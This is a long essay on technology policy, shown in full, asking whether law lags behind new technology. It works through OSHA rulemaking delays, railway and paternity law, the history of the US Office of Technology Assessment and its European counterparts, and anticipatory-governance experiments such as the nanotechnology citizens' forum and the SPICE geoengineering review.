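| 1990s | 23 | 118 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 |

The average across all three decades is about 93 months, or seven and three-quarter years. These figures only partly support the claim that rulemaking is slowing down. The average time fell in the 2000s, but OSHA finished fewer than half as many standards, and it may have put off the hardest ones. The averages leave out any standard that OSHA never finished. They also measure time from when OSHA began work, not from when someone first reported the danger, so the full decision delay was usually longer.

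Experts and officials blamed OSHA's slowness in setting standards on extra procedures, shifting priorities and the demanding tests that courts apply to those standards. GAO noted in 2012 that the agency also depends on slow site visits for information about hazards. But OSHA took about 50 per cent longer than the EPA and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, two agencies with similar requirements (Insurance Journal, 2012).

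Expensive rules seem to have slowed down elsewhere too. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* describes the advocacy group of that name's count of rules expected to have an economic effect of $100 million or more in a year. The rules that agencies finished in 2016 had taken an average of 3.8 years, compared with the usual 2.4. OSHA's rule on silica dust took more than 19 years. Doctors have known for well over a century that this dust scars the lungs, so rapid technological change cannot explain the delay.

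Courts are slow partly by design. Judges follow earlier decisions so that people can rely on the law, and a case can take years to reach a final appeal. In 2001 a federal appeals court judged what Microsoft had done to its competitors six years earlier, and remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

Adam Thierer, an American policy writer who favours light regulation, argued on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) that the market had made the government's case against Microsoft moot, because the web browsers Firefox and Chrome became serious competitors without regulators' help. The dates don't fit his account very well, since Microsoft and the government settled in late 2001, before Firefox came out in 2004 and Chrome in 2008. The settlement also limited how Microsoft could treat its rivals, which may have helped the browsers compete.

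### Who gains from waiting?

A new technology often brings quick profits to a few companies, while its harms come later and fall on many people. Suppose a product earns its maker $50 million a year and does $2 of damage a year to each of 50 million people. The damage is twice the profit, but the company has $50 million a year to defend, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing the product over $2.

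A long delay before the harm appears makes this worse. Mesothelioma appears roughly 40 years after exposure to asbestos. An official who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would value $100 million of damage that far away at only about $14 million today. Many of the eventual victims also won't know that they have reason to complain.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses similar reasoning, from the economist Mancur Olson, to argue against regulation. Large companies study every clause of a proposed rule while voters barely notice it, so the rule may end up protecting those companies from smaller competitors. For example, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi when the state required social media platforms to check users' ages. Olson's theory therefore predicts bad rules as readily as missing ones, and it cannot show on its own that a government acted too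 late.

Thierer attributes the pacing problem to technological, social and political causes. Inventors keep combining chips, sensors and software, which are all getting cheaper. People soon take a new product for granted and expect a better one, which makes it hard for politicians to take it away. American governments have added new programmes on top of old ones until they can hardly adapt.

The social cause has the best historical support, because it is one of the ways technologies become entrenched. The technological cause needs more argument. Thierer notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades, but a lower price makes new law necessary only if it leads people to do something existing law handles badly.

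### When does the public notice?

People judge a risk partly by how easily they can recall examples of it. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked American volunteers how often various things killed people. The volunteers thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed roughly 15 times as many. Accidents make the news more often than deaths from familiar illnesses do.

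Public attention to a risk also fades. The economist Justin Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9 per cent after a flood, then gradually returned to its earlier level over roughly nine years. The risk of another flood probably changed very little in that time.

Legislators respond to the same events. A bill to strengthen American drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and by the following June Congress had passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. Congress had also argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it legislated within 17 months. The dangers were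 already known in both cases, so the disasters mostly helped by winning votes. Lead and asbestos did their damage slowly and out of sight, which probably helps explain why action on them took so much longer.

Some effects never produce a single dramatic event. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha point out in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Facebook users learned only gradually that posts meant for friends could also reach parents or employers. Europeans gained a right to have search engines remove outdated links only after about twenty years of growing internet traffic.

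The public can also react quickly. Dickinson describes an 1899 article in a Brooklyn newspaper that warned of "brain-rot contagion" from magazines. In 1954 a psychiatrist's book blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, a Senate subcommittee held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code to head off regulation, all within the year. People seem to react fastest to harms that are easy to picture, whether or not those harms are real.

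### Four legal problems on one railway

Lawyers who say that the law is behind may mean several things. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) distinguishes four kinds of legal problem that new technologies cause, and railways caused all four.

One reason law can lag is that technology lets people do new things, which may need special laws. Railways, for example, created a need for laws that nobody had needed before. Trains endangered workers and the towns they passed through, so some people wanted safety rules. Others wanted subsidies so that companies would build more lines.

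Another reason law responds slowly is uncertainty about which existing rules apply. If a train killed a farmer's animal in Illinois, the company's liability depended on whether a railway line was more like a public highway or private land. The state's supreme court decided that it was a kind of highway, so the company had no duty to fence it. A later case decided that question differently, but the railway won again.

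A clear rule can also cover too much or too little. Carriers normally had to deliver goods to the customer's own premises, which a train can't do. Railway companies relied on rights to cross land far from their own property. The law did not let owners transfer such rights, but courts made an exception for commercial ones.

Finally, a rule can become obsolete because the reason for it has gone. In 1842 a Massachusetts court refused damages to an injured railwayman, partly on the grounds that workers were best placed to prevent accidents. That reasoning became much less plausible after air brakes and automatic couplers were invented, because the companies, not the workers, had to buy them. Few companies did so willingly, and only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 (17 per cent) had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required the equipment and barred companies without it from arguing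 that their workers had accepted the risk. Bennett Moses discusses this case as an example of a badly targeted rule, but it fits her account of obsolescence at least as well.

How long it is reasonable to wait depends on the problem. Judges could not settle the Illinois question until somebody sued, so some years of uncertainty were almost unavoidable. The brakes are a much better example of delay, because Congress acted about twenty years after the remedy became available. George Westinghouse patented his air brake in 1869 and Eli Janney his improved coupler in 1873.

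### When is a rule obsolete?

Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviewed 62 works from 1930 to 2024 that called legal rules obsolete. Only seven authors had tried to define the word. In Salvador's own definition, a rule is obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined the assumptions behind it and made it less likely to have mostly desirable effects. This can happen in four ways, and one rule may suffer from several of them:

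| What goes wrong | Example | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people obey the rule | Copyright | The internet made copying cheap and enforcement expensive |
| The rule no longer achieves its aim | US wiretapping law | It covered messages in transit, but email also sits in storage |
| The aim no longer matters | California's presumption that a husband is the father | Blood and DNA tests can identify the father |
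| The rule does new harm | A landowner's rights up to the heavens | Aircraft need to cross the land |

This makes obsolescence different from a gap in the law, where no rule exists, and from lag, which is a process rather than the condition of a particular rule. It also separates empirical questions, such as whether people still obey a rule, from the question of whether the rule's effects are desirable.

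Whether law always lags is harder to answer than Salvador's paternity example suggests. In 1872 California adopted a presumption that a husband is the father of his wife's child. Courts began using blood tests in the 1930s, but the state did not let husbands rely on them until 1980, which looks like a delay of about half a century. Salvador concludes that the tests had left the rule with no social goal to serve. But in 1989 the US Supreme Court upheld California's law against a man whose blood test showed a 98 per cent probability that he was the father of a married woman's child. The state still wanted to protect existing families from outside claims, and anyone who shares that aim will not consider the rule obsolete.

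Salvador accepts that an obsolete rule may not be worth replacing, and that diagnosing a lag in the law requires a value judgement. Ogburn had the same difficulty deciding when accident compensation became necessary.

New knowledge, like new technology, can make a rule obsolete. In 1958, when scientists thought few substances caused cancer, Congress banned any food additive found to cause it in people or animals. Later tests suggested that about half of all chemicals caused cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts ruled that only Congress could do so. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from the ban until 1996.

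### The case against a race

A later post on Technology Liberation Front objects that the pacing problem treats technology as an outside force. It argues that companies design products to suit their customers, and that people adopt them only as fast as they can adapt. This is a fair point about customers, but it overlooks other people the products affect. Children who breathed the exhaust from leaded petrol, for example, could not adapt to it, though motorists adapted to the fuel easily.

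The post also compares regulation to an investment that is hard to reverse. If better information is coming, delaying the decision can be sensible, so not every delay is a failure. But waiting helps only if someone uses the time to find out more, and British officials did not count the deaths in asbestos factories after the warning of 1898.

Jasanoff and her colleagues are more concerned with who makes the rules in the meantime. They write about CRISPR, a technique for altering DNA at a chosen point, whose route to market depends on law made long before its invention. Under American law, universities are expected to commercialise publicly funded discoveries, and patents help determine who profits. The National Institutes of Health can intervene over patents on work it has paid for, but had never done so as of 2015.

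Jasanoff and colleagues argue that the biologists at Asilomar confined the discussion to the laboratory risks they understood best, and that many then used self-regulation to avoid legislation. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." If everyone accepts that law must arrive late, a technology's makers get to govern it first. This is a good reason to distrust the claim that lawmakers are helpless, but the gap still exists. Jasanoff and colleagues themselves say that a technology's social effects are unpredictable and emerge only through long experience, which amounts to accepting that there is a substantial delay before anyone understands them.

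The American legal scholar Meg Leta Jones (2017) uses history to test the idea that law always lags behind technology. Jones reasons that if a technology's features forced the law to change, the same sequence should occur in every culture: people start doing something new, existing law fails to cope, and lawmakers reform it. Jones finds that the histories of printing, cameras, computers, the internet and drones were far more varied and political, and therefore proposes studying the "legal construction of technology", or how law helps shape a technology.

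Responses to printing varied widely between countries. English governments licensed printers and censored books before publication, while the Ottoman Empire, according to Dickinson, had no printing in Arabic script until the eighteenth century. But such variation cannot show that every country acted in time. Germany adopted workmen's compensation before the United States did, which supports Jones's view that machines do not determine laws but is also the best reason for calling the Americans late.

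General law can cover a new technology from its first day. Sherkow's *Controlling CRISPR Through Law* lists several kinds that already applied to gene editing, including approval before sale, liability for injuries, patent licences and conditions on research funding. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos. American budget laws had blocked regulators from considering such trials since 2015. China had no specific crime to charge him with. Its existing law had not stopped him, but a court used it to convict him of practising medicine illegally, and legislators created a specific offence soon afterwards.

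Dickinson makes the broadest defence of general law. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes, whatever machine the fraudster uses, and judges can extend the principles of contract and negligence case by case. A hasty statute writes lawmakers' early guesses about a technology into law, and agencies may find it too slow and risky to update the resulting rules. He accepts that new law is sometimes necessary, but thinks it should be rare, modest and general.

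His history is biased in the opposite direction from the European Environment Agency's collections of late lessons. Most of his cases are panics about media such as novels and comics, and someone who studied boilers, asbestos and lead instead would conclude that lawmakers wait far too long. Industrial accidents are the hardest case for his argument, because general negligence law applied to factories all along and still left many injured workers without compensation. Lawsuits also require proof of who caused the injury, and nobody with skin cancer could have shown which company's spray cans had thinned the ozone above them.

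### Which delays are real?

A claim of delay is strongest when both sides of an argument would have accepted a change and it still did not happen. OSHA's outdated health limits are a clear example. Experts told GAO that the agency should be able to update a group of them at once, based on standards that industry had already agreed to, but this would need a change in the law. The mismatch over ozone is another example, since no one in Congress had wanted penalties tied to a limit that no longer existed.

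Other complaints that law lags are disagreements about policy. A 1927 American law divided the radio spectrum because stations on the same frequency drowned each other out. Engineers have known ways to share frequencies since the 1940s, so some writers call exclusive licences obsolete. As Bennett Moses notes, others still think private control is the best arrangement. Faster lawmaking would not settle that disagreement, nor would it have settled the British one over embryo research.

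When regulators lack the capacity to enforce a law, it can also look as if no law exists. Thierer's examples of the pacing problem include hundreds of American clinics offering rogue stem cell treatments. The official he quotes said the Food and Drug Administration lacked the capacity to pursue them all at once, not that it had no rules to enforce.

Law therefore does not always lag, but many decisions still face long delays. The criticism does change how to explain these delays, because people who dislike a rule can use a slow procedure to postpone it without having to win the argument. When Safety+Health reported on OSHA's record in 2012, the silica rule had been under review at the White House budget office for more than two years, and a critic of the delays blamed political interference. Employers and unions did disagree about silica, but years of review do not resolve such a dispute,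 and workers continue to breathe the dust during the review.

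## What did technology assessment achieve?

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, meant to inform public decisions. Ogburn's committee produced one large report of this kind in 1937. The US Congress created a permanent agency for the work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Such an office can shorten knowledge delay if it studies the right subjects, but it can shorten decision delay only if lawmakers want to use its findings.

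### How the office worked

In the 1960s, many of the experts who advised Congress on new technologies worked for the government agencies that hoped to develop them. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees were relying on "the very scientists who will spend the money". The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) credits Representatives Emilio Daddario, a Democrat, and Charles Mosher, a Republican, with building support for an independent source of advice.

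Congress wanted the Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications" of technology's good and bad effects. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party regardless of which party controlled Congress. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, explains that only a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start a study. A chair could also request a study on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. Any other member had to persuade one of these people to ask for one.

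OTA's staff then defined the study with help from outside contractors and brought together a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. The report set out several options and recommended none. The National Academies, which also advise the government on science, generally ask their experts to agree on a recommendation. A list of options was more useful to a member of Congress who had already chosen a side. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) notes that supporters and opponents of a policy often cited the same OTA report.

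Richard Sclove objected that leaving out recommendations made policy analysis look more objective than it can be, since someone still has to decide which effects are worth studying.

The Office of Technology Assessment had a bad start. By 1977 its first director had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over, and some board members had their own aides working inside it. In *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Erica Goldman describes how the office recovered. The board stopped involving itself in hiring and choosing panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of partisan fights as far as he could.

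OTA issued about 750 publications, or more than 30 a year, though the total includes background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 during the agency's last decade, and contractors did much of the remaining work. Its 1995 budget was $21.3 million, or $33.4 million in 2019 dollars.

### The polygraph study

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, and an examiner looks for changes that might indicate lying. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to use it much more widely on government employees, to investigate leaks and to screen people with access to secrets. Employees who refused a test could be penalized.

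On 3 February 1983, the House Committee on Government Operations asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether polygraph tests worked. The request came from the committee's Democratic chairman, Jack Brooks, and its senior Republican, Frank Horton. OTA reviewed existing research without running its own experiments, and published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) that November.

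OTA concluded that no single figure could describe the polygraph's accuracy, because the tests and their results varied so much. According to the abstract from NCJRS (1983), a US government library of research on crime, there was some evidence that the test worked in investigations of specific crimes, but the research did not support using it to screen employees.

A failed polygraph test is much weaker evidence in employee screening than in a criminal investigation because a smaller share of the people tested are lying. Suppose the test catches 90 per cent of liars and wrongly fails 10 per cent of truthful people. If an agency screens 1,000 employees and ten are lying, nine liars will fail, but so will 99 truthful people. If the police test ten suspects in a theft and one is guilty, about half of those who fail will be guilty on average.

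The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) stuck to the question it had been given, explaining that it did not consider privacy, ethics or whether the polygraph was useful. Leaving out usefulness mattered because a test that can't detect lies may still frighten some people into confessing, so an official could accept everything in the study and still want to use the polygraph.

Congress used the study. The House Committee on Government Operations devoted a section to it in a report on the administration's plans. In 1984 the White House suspended the polygraph part of its directive on leaks. A House bill to restrict polygraph testing in most federal agencies did not become law.

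The larger change came in private workplaces, which the committee had not asked about. Employers liked the polygraph partly because it cost less than an extensive background check (Congressional Research Service, 1985). In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from screening applicants and staff with lie detectors. They could still test an employee whom they reasonably suspected of involvement in a specific theft or similar loss. Security firms and some drug companies kept wider rights to test, and the act did not apply to government employers.

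Congress thus limited screening by private companies but let the government, whose testing had prompted the study, continue. OTA's contribution is hard to judge, because unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned against workplace testing for years and a number of states already restricted it. But the act separates screening from specific investigations, as OTA did, and members of Congress could cite the study when employers insisted that the test was reliable.

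OTA's scientific finding held up well. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences also questioned the polygraph's validity, particularly for screening job applicants. The Congressional Research Service (2007) reports that in October 2006, 23 years after OTA's study, the Department of Energy stopped using the polygraph to screen applicants and employees unless there was a specific cause.

However, American police had been using polygraphs since the 1920s, about sixty years before OTA assessed them, so none of this was an early warning.

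### Two forecasts and what happened

OTA's work on missile defence is a better test of its foresight. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". The physicist Ashton Carter, later US secretary of defence, wrote a background paper for OTA on the lasers and other beam weapons that such a shield might use. He concluded in 1984 that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy.

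The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned its technical accuracy, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of bias and of disclosing sensitive information. Gibbons chose three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence, so their advice probably reassured few critics.

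Events have supported Carter. The nuclear-powered X-ray laser, one of the programme's most heavily promoted ideas, never became a working weapon. In the early 1990s the United States gave up on stopping a full-scale Soviet attack, and it later built a few dozen ground-based interceptors to stop small attacks. President Trump ordered work on a new shield in 2025, with interceptors in space, but that does not vindicate the plans Carter was writing about.

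The warning had little effect on spending. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, said in 2019 that reading OTA's work "could have saved taxpayers $25 billion". That assumes members would have cancelled the programme if they had believed the warning. Carter's physics was not the deciding issue for some of them, who thought even a leaky shield was worth having or that the research would put pressure on the Soviet Union.

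Carter was forecasting whether a technology would work, which people generally find easier than forecasting what it will do to society. OTA tried the harder kind in a 1982 study of electronic mail, long before most people had an email address. It expected the Postal Service to lose business to computers and the volume of ordinary mail to peak and start falling in the 1990s. American mail volume did fall, but only after 2006, a decade or more later than OTA had predicted.

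### Did assessment come before the decision?

Edward Parson thinks industrial democracies have managed several kinds of technological risk fairly well, but he gives technology assessment little of the credit. He thinks it has rarely guided decisions in advance. The polygraph study mostly supports him, because it informed a decision only after the technology had spread. The missile defence paper appeared a year after Reagan committed to the programme.

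OTA's slowness was part of the difficulty. Participants at a 2018 workshop on advice for Congress recalled that its reports could take 18 months or more. A Congress lasts two years, so an 18-month study requested in July of the first year would arrive as that Congress was ending. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often came well after the decisions had been made. OTA's staff also briefed members and testified while studies were under way, so members sometimes got advice before a report was finished.

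According to the Congressional Research Service, OTA's admirers believe its work helped shape laws on energy, health care, the environment and national security. That is plausible, but the usual evidence is a list of successes, which is not enough to calculate a success rate. The European Environment Agency's collections of late lessons have the same limitation.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won the House in the 1994 elections for the first time in forty years and promised to cut waste. Physics Today calls closing OTA a political gesture, and OTA's small budget supports this view. It cost about $22 million a year, roughly one per cent of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies. The wish to save money explains why Congress cut something, but not why it chose OTA.

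Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, gave duplication as the reason, saying that the Congressional Research Service and GAO, Congress's audit office, could do the same work. He admitted that OTA had "done a good job". Senators had made the same complaint in 1979, but Congress funded OTA for another 16 years. GAO published no technology assessment until 2002, which suggests that the overlap was smaller than Packard believed.

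Many Republicans thought OTA was biased, and missile defence was their main example. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that OTA's work on it was "both pernicious and distorted". Democrats had controlled the House since OTA was founded, so they chaired all the House committees that could request a study. Even an impartial staff would have spent much of its time on Democrats' questions. The Heritage Foundation was less hostile than Helms. It attacked the missile defence study in a 1984 paper, but in the same paper it praised OTA's independence and quality controls.

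Goldman thinks OTA's underlying problem was that too few members of Congress used it, even though it had earned trust from both parties. This is plausible, since most members could not request a study themselves. But the House voted in 1995 to move OTA's functions into the Congressional Research Service, so many members thought the work was worth keeping. Supporters of one such plan wanted to cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget to $15 million. The Senate's appropriators objected that a merger would damage the research service, and Congress ultimately funded only an orderly closure.

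These explanations are largely compatible. Critics had complained about cost, duplication and slowness since the 1970s, so the change of majority must be the main reason the office closed when it did. Low demand for the office's work probably explains why the new majority could close it with so little political damage, and slow reports were one reason for the low demand.

### What replaced it

GAO began with a trial assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other body measurements to identify people at the border. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. In January 2019 it set up a larger science and technology team, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. Some of the staff audit government research programmes instead of assessing technologies, so the staff numbers overstate how close the team is to OTA in size. GAO has since published more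 assessments, including one in 2025 on the environmental and human effects of generative AI.

Congress has praised GAO's technical work for supporting hearings, improving draft bills and persuading agencies to accept recommendations. But much of this work concerns existing programmes, and one of the projects Congress singled out was the purchase of radios for the Capitol Police. Michael McCord, who served on a panel that reviewed scientific advice to Congress in 2019, observed that GAO is fundamentally designed to look backward.

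McCord's panel, from the National Academy of Public Administration, also found that Congress had become less able to use advice. Committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, and hearings fell by 63 per cent over a similar period. The panel recommended strengthening GAO and the research service and hiring more scientific advisers for committees. Physics Today reported this as a decision against reviving OTA, but panel members said they had not evaluated that option.

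Several European parliaments set up their own offices while OTA still existed, and some have lasted much longer than it did.

| Office | Who chooses the subjects | Who does the work | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1972–95 | Committee chairs, the board or the director | Up to 143 employees, plus contractors | Long reports with options |
| GAO's team, since 2019 | Congress or GAO | 49 staff at first, with plans for up to 140 | Assessments, audits and two-page explainers |
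| French parliamentary office, since 1983 | Parliament's leaders, committees and groups of members | 18 deputies and 18 senators, with a small staff | Reports by members of parliament |
| British parliamentary office, since 1989 | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | A small team, plus doctoral students on placement | Briefings of a few pages |
| Danish Board of Technology, publicly funded 1986–2011 | Its own board | A small staff, plus panels of citizens | Consensus conferences and reports |

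The French arrangement deals most directly with the problem of demand, because the people who write the reports also vote on the laws. In 1990 protests forced the government to suspend its search for a place to bury nuclear waste. The deputy Christian Bataille investigated the issue for the parliamentary office, and in 1991 Parliament passed the Bataille law, which followed much of his advice. It required 15 years of research into several ways of handling the waste before Parliament decided what to do, and Parliament took up the subject again in 2006. This is clearer evidence of influence than OTA's polygraph case provides. The disadvantage is that a politician who writes an assessment may already have a policy in mind.

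Denmark gave the work to ordinary citizens. For a consensus conference, the organisers chose about 14 volunteers of different ages, occupations and education, none of them specialists in the subject. The volunteers spent two weekends learning about it and deciding what to ask. They then questioned experts in public over several days, wrote a joint statement and presented it to politicians and the press. (Constructive and real-time technology assessment go further and bring such discussions into research and design.)

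After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament excluded work on genetically modified animals from funding under a national research programme. After another conference in 1989, it rejected the general use of radiation to preserve food but allowed it for dried spices. The panels may have influenced both decisions, or politicians may have cited them to support what they already wanted to do.

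The irradiation case also shows that having influence is different from having foresight. An international committee of experts had concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe to eat. The citizens could still reasonably ask whether Denmark needed irradiation, but if they were mainly worried about poisoning, their conference helped raise a false alarm.

The Danish board was influential and famous, but the government still withdrew its grant at the end of 2011. The board continued as a private foundation that has to find its own projects.

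### The 2026 bill

On 29 October 2026 five members of the House introduced a bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Four are Democrats, led by Mark Takano, and the fifth is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research groups for up to a year, and would have to coordinate with GAO and the research service.

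The two-week deadline addresses the complaint about slowness, but it makes duplication harder to avoid because the research service already specialises in quick answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* replies that the service has to cover every subject before Congress, while the new office would deal only with technology and also produce deeper, long-term studies. The borrowed scientists would suit the quick questions better, because someone who came for a year would leave before a long study was finished if those studies still took 18 months.

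Takano's previous attempt to revive the office, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), shows how it might attract more users and seem fairer. Any member could have requested a study, and party leaders would have appointed the board jointly. As far as practicable, the office would have done equal numbers of studies for each party. That rule would protect the minority party but could limit how many studies the office did. If one party asked for thirty studies and the other for ten, strict equality would mean turning down twenty requests.

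Will also reports that the 2026 bill specifies no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation. At OTA's 1995 cost per job, that would pay for about 34 people to serve 535 members of Congress. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million for this, but the final budget left the money out.

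The bill's prospects were poor when its sponsors introduced it, about two months before it would expire. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democrats and one Republican as sponsors of that year's House version, which died in committee. The 2022 version had 32 sponsors and the 2023 one had 11, all Democrats, although a Republican senator, Thom Tillis, co-sponsored a 2023 Senate version. Because so few Republicans have sponsored these bills, Obernolte's support matters more than one sponsor's usually would. OTA's board was split evenly between the parties throughout its existence, but that did not save the agency once the party that trusted it less controlled the budget.

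## What does anticipatory governance add, and does it work?

The Office of Technology Assessment tried to tell Congress what new technologies would do, and its reports often arrived after the main decisions. Other researchers have tried to make the people who fund, develop and use a technology better at noticing problems and changing course, instead of forecasting its effects. The best-known version of this approach is anticipatory governance, which means building society's ability to explore possible futures, involve the public and influence research while people can still shape a technology.

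### From forecasting to steering

The change began in the Netherlands in the mid-1980s with constructive technology assessment. Johan Schot and Arie Rip, two of its leading theorists, argued that technology and society change each other, so they wanted assessment to be part of design. The developers of a hospital scanner, for example, might work through scenarios with nurses, patients and insurers before settling on a design.

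In 2002 the American scholars David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, in which social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers. The social scientists track publications and patents, survey the public, discuss scenarios with citizens and observe the researchers at work. The researchers hear the results while they can still change their research.

Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, argue that foresight, public engagement and the integration of social scientists into research have to go together. Scenarios give the public something to discuss, and the discussion shows scientists which values are at stake. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, argues that "anticipate" does not mean "predict". He traces "anticipate" to the Latin for taking possession beforehand and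 connects it with "capacity". Accordingly, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines the approach as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

Responsible innovation, which Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out in 2013, is closely related to anticipatory governance. In *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues ask researchers to anticipate effects, reflect on their own assumptions, deliberate with other people and respond to what they learn. They also want researchers to question what their work is for, which a study of side effects can easily leave out.

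### Nanotechnology in the United States

When Congress authorised the national nanotechnology programme in 2003, it required research on social effects and regular public input. The National Science Foundation planned to spend about $13 million on one centre for this work, but then funded two. Arizona State University got $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara $5 million, for 2005 to 2010. Together they received about $2.2 million a year, while the government was spending more than $1 billion a year on nanotechnology. Splitting the money made the Arizona centre drop two of its four planned themes, including environment, health and safety.

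For foresight, the centre's staff wrote short scenes about future technologies, had nanoscientists remove the technical mistakes, and distributed them for discussion in classrooms and elsewhere. They also held three scenario workshops. One was with a laboratory developing a tabletop device to find signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear. Another was with a group trying to turn sunlight into liquid fuel, and the third was about the future of anticipatory governance. Guston reports that the workshop on the diagnostic device led its developers to change the focus of their research. This is the centre's clearest effect on a technology, but Guston was the centre's director, and the new focus was not necessarily better.

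Integration meant putting social scientists in laboratories. Ten doctoral students worked on twenty laboratory studies in North America, western Europe and East Asia. Besides observing, they asked scientists about decisions as they came up, including what else the scientists could do and what might follow. According to Guston, the scientists became more aware of their choices and sometimes changed how they worked. In a separate ethics project, a team met one laboratory group five times, and the group mostly wanted to discuss its treatment of research animals, many of them primates, a problem that could be identified without a scenario.

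The largest engagement exercise was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008. It was about using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities, for instance with brain-computer implants. Organisers chose 89 people from more than 350 applicants at six sites from New Hampshire to California. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, count 74 participants. They read 61 pages of background material, met for two weekends and took part in nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts. Each received $500.

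All six groups were worried about whether regulation would be effective, and five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement. The share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 per cent before the forum to 66 per cent afterwards.

Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, found that forum participants had learned about the subject and become more trusting. But he could compare at most 73 people before and after, and he had no control group, so some of the change might have come from reading the background material alone. The participants were also politically unbalanced, with 44 per cent Democrats and 9 per cent Republicans, because only 11 Republicans had applied. Cobb concluded that such forums were not obviously better than cheaper ways of producing informed opinion.

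### Who has to listen?

The organisers modelled the forum on Denmark's consensus conferences, which reported to a parliament that sometimes acted on their reports. *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out that the American forum had no formal link to anyone's decisions. A year later Guston arranged a briefing for members of Congress interested in nanotechnology, and the Colorado participants wrote an open letter to their representatives. The forum's participants left more confident in their ability to deliberate, but less likely than before to agree that policymakers listen to people like them.

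Public input is more likely to influence decisions when the organisation asking for it controls the money. In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council consulted the public about nanotechnology in healthcare. A letter in Times Higher Education confirmed that the results, along with advice from researchers and users, helped decide which areas a call for proposals would cover. The letter denied that the public had turned the council against nanotechnology in general.

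### The SPICE balloon

The same council gave responsible innovation a much harder test with SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a British project on whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth. Its engineers planned to fly a balloon at a height of one kilometre in October 2011 and pump 150 litres of water up a hose. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* explains that they wanted to measure how the balloon and hose moved in the wind, to help design a system 20 kilometres high.

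The council made the flight depend on a stage-gate review, in which a project must meet set criteria before it can go on to its next stage. In June 2011 a panel made up of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists considered five criteria. Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, gives the results:

| What the team had to show | Result |
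|---|---|
| The test is safe and its main risks are acceptable | Passed |
| The test complies with regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain clearly what the project is and what it is for | Pending |
| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and will review them as it learns more | Pending |
| The team has ways to find out what the public and interested groups think of those uses | Pending |

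An ordinary safety review would have covered only the criteria in the first two rows and approved the balloon flight. The other criteria were mostly about what the test might lead to.

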